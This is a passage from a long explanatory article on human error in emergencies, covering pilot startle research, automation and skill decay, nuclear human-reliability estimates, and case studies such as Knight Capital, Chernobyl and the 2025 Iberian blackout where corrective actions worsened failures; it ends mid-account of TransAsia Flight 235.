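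In a later article for aviation professionals, *Keep Calm and Reframe*, Landman, Groen and colleagues concluded that even a minor surprise can lead people to respond by reflex instead of analysis. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, similarly warns that pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Landman (2018) found that unpredictable and varied practice prepares pilots better for unexpected events than the usual predictable practice does.

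### A 2026 experiment with a different result

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues, a Delft group that includes Landman, published an experiment designed to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft. Two flights were normal. The others included events meant to be startling, such as a lightning strike at night; surprising, such as the main display going black; or both, such as heavy cargo sliding towards the tail with a loud scraping noise.

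While they flew, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The researchers used the delay before each click to measure how quickly the pilots could process information. After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

Pilots who reported more startle were slower, by 49 milliseconds for each extra point on the scale, after adjusting for differences between pilots and between scenarios. The researchers found no significant separate effect of surprise.

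This result need not conflict with the stall experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Landman and colleagues tested whether pilots chose and carried out the right procedure, which depends on having the right frame. Chen and colleagues measured how fast pilots did a simple side task, which they can do with the wrong frame or none at all. Chen and colleagues also suspected that their surprising events were too easy to explain. A pilot whose display goes black knows at once that the display has failed, so he has little reframing to do.

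The effect of startle was also small: the full range of possible ratings corresponded to a difference of about a fifth of a second in response time. An engine failure slowed the pilots by about a quarter of a second whatever they reported feeling, and their accuracy on the number task dropped by about 25 percentage points. The lightning strike and the black display disrupted the pilots only briefly, but in the three scenarios where they had to fight the controls, their responses stayed slow for all 28 seconds measured. Most of the loss of capacity in those scenarios probably came from the work of flying rather than from emotion. This is relevant to Flight 447, where the pilot flying was struggling with a roll that his own corrections kept going.

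Everyone in the study knew they were in a simulator, so real emergencies presumably cause much stronger startle. The pilots also rated themselves after each flight, and those who had performed badly may have remembered being more startled. More experienced pilots lost less speed on the number task, which could be because practice helps or because pilots who handle pressure badly tend to leave the profession.

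### Taking over from automation

In the experiments on startle and surprise, the pilots were mostly flying the aircraft themselves when the trouble began. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied what happens when people have been leaving decisions to a computer. Participants chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. They compared five levels of control, from choosing entirely by hand, through approving or vetoing the program's choice, to full automation. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide unaided.

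People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked by hand. Tests of their awareness suggested that this was because they understood less well what the basic facts meant for their task, though they had taken in those facts about as well as the others. The harm was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that it arose mainly because the operators' role was passive, since people understand information better when they have to use it.

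Slower decisions about a route, with nothing at stake, are very different from losing an aircraft, but later experiments have found similar effects in other tasks. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved while performance after a failure got worse. Performance after a failure declined most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, and an aircraft's autopilot is well past that point.

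Pilots seem to lose some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds had wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

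Bainbridge expected both physical skill and knowledge to decay, and this study suggests that knowledge decays more easily. The study does not rule out poor manual skill as a factor in Flight 447, because the co-pilots had never been taught to handle an airliner near its maximum altitude and so had no such skill to retain. But they also failed to recognise what the missing speeds implied, which is the kind of difficulty that Casner and colleagues saw.

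### Turning minutes into probabilities

Nuclear plant operators usually have more time than pilots do, and engineers who assess accident risk need to know how much that extra time helps. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG/CR-1278, 1983), written by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a table for estimating this.

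To use the table, an analyst calculates how long the plant can go after the first clear alarm before damage becomes unavoidable, then subtracts the time operators need to carry out the correct action. The remainder is the time available for diagnosis. If core damage becomes unavoidable after 35 minutes and the action takes five, the crew has 30 minutes to work out what is wrong.

The table gives the probability that the whole control-room team will have failed to diagnose the event by a given time. It has a cautious set of values for a first rough assessment and a standard set for detailed work.

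| Minutes available for diagnosis | Cautious value | Standard value | Uncertainty range of the standard value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none given |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 to 0.003 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000003 to 0.0003 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, the standard values follow a simple rule:

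probability of failed diagnosis = 10^(−minutes ÷ 10)

Every ten extra minutes makes failure ten times less likely. In the example, a crew with 30 minutes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the action took 15 minutes instead of five, the crew would have 20 minutes and a 1 in 100 chance of failing.

Swain and Guttmann assumed that if a second abnormal event closely follows the first, the crew needs about ten minutes longer to bring the probability of failing to diagnose it down to the same level. Analysts should use the top of the probability range when operators have not trained for the event, and the bottom when they have often practised a well-known one. For an unfamiliar failure with 30 minutes available, this raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01.

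Specialists in human reliability estimated these numbers mainly by judgement, because there were hardly any measurements of crews diagnosing real emergencies. They gave wide ranges to reflect this, but the ranges are also judgements. Simulator tests can check the first part of the curve, but not the low probabilities further along. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, researchers would need to observe about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Crews in a simulator also expect trouble, which helped Casner's 747 pilots considerably.

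Critics have also questioned whether time deserves so much weight. Three crews mentioned earlier faced a stuck-open pressurizer relief valve. The crew at Beznau, who may have had a better indicator, found it in about three minutes, the crew at Davis-Besse in 20 to 25, and the crew at Three Mile Island in about 140. For 140 minutes, the table gives a probability of failure below one in 10,000. A single accident cannot refute that figure, and Swain and Guttmann were writing for control rooms that had improved since 1979. But the differences among the crews suggest that displays and training can matter more than time. Later methods give time a smaller role. SPAR-H, which the Commission published in 2005, starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for any diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for available time, stress, complexity, training and other conditions.

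The shape of the curve is a more basic problem. It keeps falling, as if crews kept looking for the answer until they found it, but a crew that thinks it already has the answer stops looking. Suppose that 1 per cent of crews (an invented figure) settle on a wrong explanation and never give it up. The probability of failure can then never fall below 1 per cent, however long crews have. At 60 minutes it would be about a hundred times the table's standard value. Extra time helps those crews only if something makes them look again, such as a new person arriving in the control room.

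The calculation also assumes that the crew's actions during diagnosis don't affect how much time is available. At Three Mile Island, the operators shortened that time by cutting back the emergency cooling within the first five minutes. An analyst calculating beforehand how long the crew would have to find the stuck valve would have assumed that the emergency cooling pumps were running.

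## How a corrective action causes the accident

The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling, which would have protected the primary loop's pipes if the loop had really been full. Because the loop was boiling, the cutback uncovered the core. The operators would have seen the same high level on the gauge and moved the same controls in either case. Many remedies can help or harm depending on the situation. Water puts out burning wood but spreads burning oil, so a person who misjudges the fire can carry out the remedy perfectly and still make the fire worse.

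A wrong explanation does no harm until somebody acts on it. Some wrong actions waste only a few seconds, as when a doctor passes a suction catheter down a clear breathing tube, but others turn a survivable fault into an accident.

### What makes an intervention dangerous

Some actions remove a safeguard that is still working, such as the injection pumps at Three Mile Island or the healthy engines on the Merlin and at Kegworth. Designers often build a system to survive the loss of any one component. Grid engineers call this the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of components. After a fault has disabled one component, an operator who switches off a healthy one causes a second loss, which the design may not cover.

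Some actions cannot be undone in the time that remains. A pilot can restart a jet engine, but the Kegworth crew had less than a minute to do it. Shutting down an engine may therefore be reversible at cruising height but not near the ground.

An action is harder to judge when its effect is delayed. In *The Logic of Failure* (1996), Dietrich Dörner describes an experiment in which people had to regulate a supermarket's cold store by hand after its automatic control had failed. Because the temperature responded slowly to the dial, many participants saw nothing happen and turned it further, so the temperature overshot, and they then overcorrected the other way. Delay can also hide a mistake until it is too late to correct. At Three Mile Island, the top of the core stayed covered for well over an hour after the operators cut back injection.

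An action can also correct one quantity while disturbing another. Stopping the coolant pumps at Three Mile Island protected them from damaging vibration, but it ended the flow that was still cooling the fuel. Operators easily miss such side effects because they are watching the quantity they are trying to correct.

### Whether to act or to check

Whether an operator who is fairly sure of a diagnosis should act at once or check it first depends on the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, the loss a wrong action would cause, and the loss from delay. Suppose the operator is 90 per cent sure, each minute of delay causes 1 unit of loss, and an irreversible action based on a wrong diagnosis causes 50.

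expected loss of acting at once = chance of being wrong × loss from a wrong action = 0.10 × 50 = 5

Now suppose that a one-minute check would raise the operator's confidence to 99 per cent.

expected loss of checking first = cost of the delay + remaining chance of being wrong × loss from a wrong action = 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5

Checking first is clearly better in this case. The check reduces the expected loss from a wrong action from 5 to 0.5, so it is worth making as long as the minute's delay adds a loss of less than 4.5. If the fault is spreading so fast that the delay adds a loss of 10, checking first has an expected loss of 10.5, and the operator should act at once.

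A check is useful only if it can show that the operator's first diagnosis is wrong. The figure of 99 per cent assumes that in 100 such emergencies the first diagnosis would be wrong ten times, and that the check would expose nine of those errors in time for the operator to do the right thing instead. The table keeps that assumption except where noted.

| Situation | Expected loss of acting at once | Expected loss of checking first | Better choice |
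|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure, a minute costs 1 | 5 | 1.5 | Check |
| 90% sure, a minute costs 10 | 5 | 10.5 | Act |
| Feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time, a minute costs 1 | 15 | 2.5 | Check |
| 99% sure, a minute costs 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | Act |
| 90% sure, a minute costs 1, but the operator can undo the action, so a mistake costs only 5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | Act |
| 90% sure, a minute costs 1, but the check exposes no wrong diagnoses | 5 | 6 | Act |

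Checking is more valuable when an operator is overconfident, but an overconfident operator is less likely to check. Whether the action can be undone matters as much as the operator's confidence. The last row describes a check that gives the same result for both faults, such as looking again at a reading that either fault would produce.

After one successful check, the remaining expected loss is 0.5, so a second check that takes another full minute would add more loss than it could prevent, however good it is.

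This calculation is more useful to people who write procedures than to pilots, who won't do it in the cockpit and would have to guess the numbers anyway. Procedure writers can decide in advance which actions need a check and which ones operators should take immediately. They can also look for ways to change the numbers. Nuclear designers do so with grace periods, which ensure that waiting does little harm in the first minutes after a fault.

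Sometimes the operator has a third choice, an action that is right under either explanation. The Merlin's running landing was one, and with it, waiting to shut down the engines would have had almost no downside.

### Why people prefer to act

Operators often feel that they must act immediately even when they have time to wait, partly because other people will judge them. If they lose the plant, they will find it easier to defend having carried out a familiar drill than having done nothing.

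Experiments on regret suggest this pull depends on what people consider normal. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) that many people would rather leave a hypothetical child unvaccinated than risk killing it with the vaccine, even when the disease was the greater danger. But Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002) that this preference for inaction reversed after a bad result. People expected a football coach whose team had lost to regret a second defeat more if he had kept the same players than if he had changed them. An alarm probably affects operators similarly, since it signals that something has already gone wrong and makes doing nothing look like neglect.

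Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues looked for the same pull towards action among professionals in *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (2007). In 286 penalty kicks, goalkeepers stayed in the centre of the goal only about 6 per cent of the time, although they saved about a third of the kicks when they stayed and about one in seven when they dived. This popular example is not a strong one, because the save rate for staying is based on only about 18 kicks, and kickers would presumably aim elsewhere if goalkeepers stayed put more often.

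Training probably strengthens the urge to act. Instructors use simulator time to rehearse responses, so trainees seldom practise an emergency in which the best response is to leave the controls alone. In incidents before Flight 447, Airbus crews who lost their airspeed readings did roughly that and came to little harm.

Alarms also draw attention to the fault the operator is trying to correct, but usually no alarm warns that the correction is about to cause a different problem.

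### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error on one of eight computer servers, which its own engineers spread to the other seven. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

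The servers ran SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

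In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

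Senior staff soon saw a large volume of trades building up in an account that held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The engineers searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to stop the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began to malfunction as the eighth had.

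In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

The SEC did not report what the engineers were thinking, but their action suggests that they blamed the new code, a natural suspicion on its first day of handling customers' orders. Returning to the previous version is a standard remedy for a faulty software release, and it would have worked if the new code had contained the error. But the new code was the only thing keeping Power Peg off, so the engineers removed a working safeguard, much as the Merlin crew did.

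Comparing the servers might have corrected the diagnosis, since seven were working and one was not. But this could have been slow, because Knight had no control that checked the orders leaving SMARS against those entering it. Meanwhile, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been right whichever code was at fault. It would have interrupted service to customers, but it would have stopped the losses from growing while the engineers looked for the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It did not estimate how much of the $460 million loss came after the engineers removed the code, so their mistake may account for much of it or only a little.

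Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a test after the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, the harmful action was an emergency shutdown, which operators of any reactor learn to perform when in doubt. At 1:23:04 a.m. on 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, began testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power some of the cooling pumps. At 1:23:40, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor operator pressed the emergency shutdown button on the foreman's instructions. Three seconds later, emergency signals showed that power was climbing too fast and had passed 530 megawatts, up from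 about 200 when the test began. Explosions destroyed the reactor a few seconds after that.

The button sent the control rods into the core. In an RBMK reactor, most of the rods had an upper part that absorbed neutrons, which slows the chain reaction, and a lower part made of graphite, which absorbs very few. Water also absorbs neutrons, so the graphite kept it out of the rod's channel when the operators raised the rod. A fully raised rod still left about a metre of water in the channel below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, removing an absorber from the bottom of the core while the rod's absorbing part was only beginning to enter at the top. For the first few seconds, lowering a rod could therefore speed up the reaction in the lower core.

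This hardly mattered when only a few rods moved from the top. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, but later reconstructions put the figure that night at about eight. Nearly all the rods were fully raised, so the button sent them down together. They needed about 18 seconds to reach the bottom. The harm came at once, and the rods stopped partway, before the benefit could follow.

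Specialists disagree about whether pressing the emergency shutdown button at Chernobyl started the power runaway. In one account, power was already rising because the pumps had slowed and water at the bottom of the core had begun to boil. The steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water it replaced, which increased the power. In the other account, inserting the control rods started the runaway, through what engineers call the positive scram effect.

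An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency held in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, that the reduced flow of water "was at least in part the cause of the accident". Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, disputed this in *Nuclear Engineering International*. He wrote that the flow had dropped by only 10 per cent in the 36 seconds before the button was pressed, that the automatic regulator had compensated, and that the recorded power had not risen. Dyatlov had gone to prison for his part in the accident and had reason to blame the design, but his argument rests on a power graph that the Soviet authorities had submitted in 1986.

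The dispute bears on why the foreman gave the order. If power was already rising, he may have been responding to an emergency. Otherwise, he may have been ending the test and shutting the reactor down for planned maintenance, as Dyatlov said. The foreman and the operator died within weeks. A Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg later examined the records but could not establish why he gave the order.

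Neither version is a clear case of misdiagnosis. The foreman either saw power rising, explained it correctly and chose the standard remedy, or was ending a test and had no fault to diagnose. The mistaken belief was that the button would always reduce power, which was about how the reactor worked in general rather than what had gone wrong that night. Another minute of checking would not have exposed the mistake, because no instrument in the control room could have shown what the rods would do.

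Physicists measured the rods' positive effect on reactivity in 1983, while commissioning an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, and word of it reached the reactor's designers. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, notes in a review of the later findings that similar events had happened before the accident and that nobody had applied their lessons. Chernobyl's operators did not know about the effect, just as the crew at Three Mile Island had never heard about Davis-Besse.

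At a meeting in Vienna four months after the accident, Soviet experts attributed it mainly to six rule violations by operators. According to JAEA, reports from the early 1990s shifted the main responsibility to the reactor's design, procedures and regulation. But the IAEA's catalogue entry for *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) says the advisory group stood by its general conclusions of 1986 about the causes, and Nikolaus Muellner, who reviewed the literature thirty years after the accident, found that most authors still blame human error combined with weaknesses in the design. The two causes are hard to separate because the operators had raised too many rods, and the design made that far more dangerous than they had reason to believe.

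### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all electric power within about half a minute of the first large disconnection. In the half hour before, grid controllers had successfully corrected a different problem, but their actions raised the voltage, and high voltage then caused the collapse.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up an expert panel to investigate the blackout. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) presents the panel's work on the facts, and *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents its work on the causes. The panel had 49 members by the end. Its two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, although ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists an expert from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, among the members. The panel did not assign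 liability.

#### How the measures raised the voltage

Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long transmission line supplies a roughly steady amount whenever it is connected, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so if the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage.

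At 12:03 the power flows and voltages in Spain began to swing about 0.6 times a second. The swings lasted nearly five minutes and moved the voltage by up to 30 kilovolts (kV) on a 400 kV network. At 12:19 a second, slower oscillation began, with generators in the Iberian Peninsula swinging against those in the rest of Europe. Large oscillations can break up a grid. In *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, Anthony Maio of the University of Liège notes that damping became negative at about 12:19, meaning the swings were growing by themselves.

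Spanish and French controllers responded to two oscillations by following a protocol they had agreed in advance. They connected extra lines, reduced exports from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), they cut exports to France by 800 megawatts (MW) after the first oscillation and increased the total cut to 1,300 MW after the second. They also cut exports to Portugal by 545 MW.

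The extra lines supplied more reactive power, and the smaller exports reduced the current in the lines, so the lines absorbed less of it. The cuts in output fell mainly on solar plants in southern Spain, far from the French border, so many lines in between carried less current. The plants also absorbed less reactive power, because they absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output.

Another precaution also raised the voltage. Because the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, controllers had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. When the voltage began to rise at 12:22, eleven minutes before the blackout, they started to reconnect the reactors by hand. They also asked for a gas-fired plant in the south to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

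#### The collapse

At 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was within its limits, but then it began to climb quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz disconnected another 727 MW, and within about two more seconds plants in several provinces disconnected 928 MW. Each plant had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:24 the Spanish and Portuguese grids had collapsed, too quickly for any controller to have diagnosed or stopped the cascade.

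According to ENTSO-E (2026), the panel identified the causes as oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how voltage was regulated, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections, and uneven stabilisation capabilities. The table breaks these down, using the panel's presentation and *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the final report.

| Factor | What the panel found |
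|---|---|
| Oscillations | The measures against them raised the voltage. Some large generators lacked stabilisers, which weakened the grid's damping. |
| Narrow voltage margin | Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that same figure. |
| Renewable plants | They absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not respond to the voltage. |
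| Conventional plants | Several did not absorb as much as the rules required, and the rules set no standard for fast changes and no financial penalty. |
| Shunt reactors | Controllers had to switch them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected at 12:32. |
| Rapid changes in output | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW shortly after 12:32, and absorbed less reactive power as a result. |
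| Small generators | Rooftop solar systems, which grid controllers could not see, disconnected as the voltage rose. This changed the flows and raised the voltage further. |
| Protection settings | Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief rise pass. |

None of these factors would have caused the collapse alone. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power control could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

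#### Whether the controllers misread the fault

This too is an unclear case of misdiagnosis, because the controllers recognised the oscillations, applied the agreed measures, and saw the oscillations die down. They also noticed the rising voltage and began to correct it. Red Eléctrica argues that every measure was necessary because damping becomes the top priority once such oscillations appear. The company has an interest in the matter. In a press note, *The SO presents its report* (2025), it blamed one group of generators for disconnecting wrongly and another for failing to control voltage. But the panel's account agrees with the company's that the measures followed the protocol, damped the oscillations and left the voltage within its operating range.

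Controllers may have partly misread the first oscillation. Red Eléctrica later concluded that a single solar plant in Badajoz had probably forced it, and that it stopped when the plant steadied. The panel also traced it to equipment in one area of southern Spain, though Maio, working from the earlier factual report, considered the origin uncertain. If one plant was driving the swings, the most direct remedy would have been to adjust or disconnect it. Controllers could not see this at the time, and their measures may have looked more effective than they were because the oscillation ended. The second oscillation was a known European pattern, and the protocol suited it well.

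How much the measures contributed is also uncertain. Power Magazine reports that the oscillations did not directly cause the blackout but helped create the conditions for it. Maio gives the measures a more central role. In what he labels his own theory, damping the oscillations led to high voltage, which led to disconnection. The voltage had settled below 420 kV by 12:32, so the measures had used up some of the margin but not all of it. The controllers' difficulty was mainly timing, because the measures against the oscillations took effect within minutes and some of the ways to lower the voltage again were slower.

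The grid's last-resort protection had a similar side effect. As generators disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic equipment began cutting off customers to bring demand back down to supply. This is the normal remedy for a shortage of generation, and the equipment worked as designed. But disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, and high voltage was causing the generators to disconnect.

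## How often intervention makes matters worse, and the problem of hindsight

Investigators studied Knight Capital, Chernobyl and the Iberian blackout because they ended badly. Interventions that work, such as an engineer removing the right piece of software, rarely get a long public report. The published cases therefore show how intervention can do harm, but not how often it does. To work out a rate, someone would have to count all the unfamiliar failures operators faced, as well as those they made worse. Aviation has come closest, because airlines and engine makers have recorded engine faults for decades.

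### The 1998 engine study

On 13 December 1994 a Jetstream 31, a small twin-propeller airliner, crashed at Raleigh-Durham in North Carolina, killing 15 passengers and both crew. American investigators concluded that the pilot had wrongly assumed an engine had failed. The FAA suspected that other accidents had happened the same way and asked the aerospace industry to investigate. The American and European industry associations, AIA and AECMA, brought together manufacturers, pilots, regulators and accident investigators.

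*Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (Sallee and Gibbons, 1998) covers events in which a single engine or propeller system malfunctioned in a way the crew should have been able to handle, but the crew responded inappropriately. It reports 79 such events among large Western-built jets between 1959 and 1996, including 34 accidents.

| What happened | Events | Accidents |
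|---|---|---|
| Crew rejected the take-off | 30 | 16 |
| Crew lost control | 14 | 12 |
| Crew shut down or throttled back a healthy engine | 27 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 4 |

In 27 of the 30 rejected take-offs, the crew tried to stop at or above V1, the speed beyond which there may not be enough runway left to stop. The usual trigger was an engine surge, which at high power is as loud as a shotgun fired ten feet away. One captain took it for a bomb. Flight recorders showed that crews often decided and acted within two seconds. In every accident that followed a rejected take-off above V1, the aircraft would have flown satisfactorily. The crews wrongly concluded that it could not fly, in which case stopping would have been right.

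Shutting down the wrong engine, as at Kegworth, was nearly as common but led to only two accidents. Most crews who make this mistake evidently have enough height, time or remaining power to survive it.

Human-factors specialists also counted 218 errors in the 79 events, nearly three per event. They classed 81 as misinterpretations of what was happening and only 18 as slips or lapses. This suggests that misreading a fault is a much bigger problem than reaching for the wrong control, though the specialists worked from short summaries and already knew how each event had ended.

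The evidence on propeller aircraft was much thinner. The group collected 114 events and kept 75, most of which ended in loss of control. Few of the aircraft had flight data recorders and few of the crews survived, so the group often could not tell whether the pilots had recognised the malfunction. In six cases a pilot shut down the wrong engine. Three of those were training flights on which the instructor had deliberately throttled back the other engine.

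Simulated engine failures during training flights on large jets caused 30 accidents between 1959 and 1998, almost as many as the 34 the group found in ordinary service. The group recommended moving this training into simulators.

Sallee and Gibbons wrote that crews recognise and handle the vast majority of engine malfunctions appropriately, but they had no count of these successes, so their study gives the number of crew failures without the total number of attempts. It also left out helicopters, although the group acknowledged a similar situation there and recommended a separate study.

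### Whether crews were getting worse

The number of these accidents per flight had stayed roughly constant for many years while engines became much more reliable. Sallee and Gibbons inferred that crews had become more likely to respond badly when an engine did malfunction. The reasoning is simple:

accidents per flight = malfunctions per flight × chance that a malfunction leads to such an accident

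If malfunctions become half as common and the accident rate stays the same, each malfunction is twice as likely to lead to an accident. Pilots were also getting less practice. The group estimated that a pilot would have, on average, 0.7 to 0.9 engine malfunctions in service over a career, so many would never have one.

However, the group measured reliability mainly by how often engines shut down in flight. Loud surges during take-off, which caused many of the accidents, may not have declined at the same pace. A more detailed analysis of one manufacturer's fleet, in the same report, compared bad responses directly with alarming symptoms at high speed on the runway, and the rate of bad responses per symptom was constant.

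Engine and aircraft makers later repeated this analysis with data from 1973 to 2018. In the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021), they divided the number of take-offs that crews rejected above V1 by the number of startling engine symptoms during the fast part of the take-off run. The ratio peaked at about one in five in the mid-1980s, fell to about one in 500 in the decade after 2000, and then settled at about one in 100.

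This is probably the best available estimate of how often crews make a harmful choice in one kind of emergency, but it covers only one decision and one manufacturer's engines. It may also exaggerate the problem, because the analysts counted only the kinds of symptom that had led to at least one late rejected take-off. Still, it contradicts the idea that crews were steadily getting worse and shows that the rate can vary a hundredfold in the same industry.

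### Later counts

The FAA and AIA's *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit* (2017) lists 19 serious events from 2001 to 2012 in which a crew mishandled an engine malfunction. Fourteen were in the two most severe categories, which include the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths. That is about one in every 48 million jet flights and one in every 5.3 million turboprop flights. The report lists the total number of mishandled malfunctions, including harmless ones, as unknown, so the share that ended badly cannot be calculated from it.

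Misdiagnosis accounts for only some of the 14 events. In the clearest case, a turboprop crew shut down an engine after a fire warning. The warning continued, so they pulled the fire handle for the other engine, which was healthy, and crashed. In another case, a jet lost power in one engine at take-off and someone pulled the other engine back to idle. Investigators could not explain why. The crash killed 102 people. Most of the other events were rejected take-offs or losses of control.

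Australian figures give some idea of how often pilots handle engine problems successfully. *Power plant failures in turboprop-powered aircraft 2012 to 2016*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), counts 417 reported occurrences involving turboprop engines. Five were accidents, and according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB publishes report on power plant-related incidents on turboprop aircraft*, four of these were engine failures on agricultural flights. Among 244 cases of abnormal engine indications, the Flight Safety Foundation found only one accident, in which the pilot shut down an engine after a fire warning and landed in sand beside the runway. About 99 per cent of the occurrences ended without an accident, but many were presumably minor, and pilots may have mishandled some without consequences.

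Simulator studies avoid these gaps because researchers choose the fault in advance and count every participant. Sallee and Gibbons describe a 1997 study in which William Shontz, a human-factors specialist, exposed pilots to an unexpected engine surge at high power. The pilots believed they were testing a procedure for avoiding collisions with terrain. They interpreted the surge in widely different ways and called for different procedures, but none of them acted on the wrong engine.

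A study of US Army helicopter pilots by Robert Wildzunas and colleagues had a worse result. Nearly 15 per cent reacted incorrectly to an engine emergency in a Black Hawk simulator, and a quarter of those errors ended in the loss of both engines and a simulated fatal crash. This suggests a fatal error rate of about 4 per cent, but the study covered only one type of helicopter and a small number of pilots.

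### The nuclear record

Nuclear operators face serious faults so rarely that nobody has enough cases to calculate a comparable rate. In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's office for analysing operating experience reported that staff at American plants had inappropriately bypassed or disabled safety equipment in 14 events over 41 months, none of which damaged a reactor core. The country had about 110 reactors at the time, so this was roughly one event for every 27 years of reactor operation.

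The count is incomplete in the same way as the aviation figures, since nobody recorded how often operators bypassed equipment for good reasons or corrected a mistake before it mattered. It does show that errors of commission continued after Three Mile Island. The Commission's researchers considered this important because such errors were common in serious real events, while risk assessments still dealt mostly with omissions.

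### TransAsia Flight 235

On 4 February 2015 an ATR 72-600, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Songshan airport in Taipei with 58 people on board. During the climb, the right-hand propeller feathered without a command from the crew, meaning its blades turned edge-on to the air and stopped producing thrust. Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council thought an intermittent fault in the automatic feathering unit might have caused this, according to AIN's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016).

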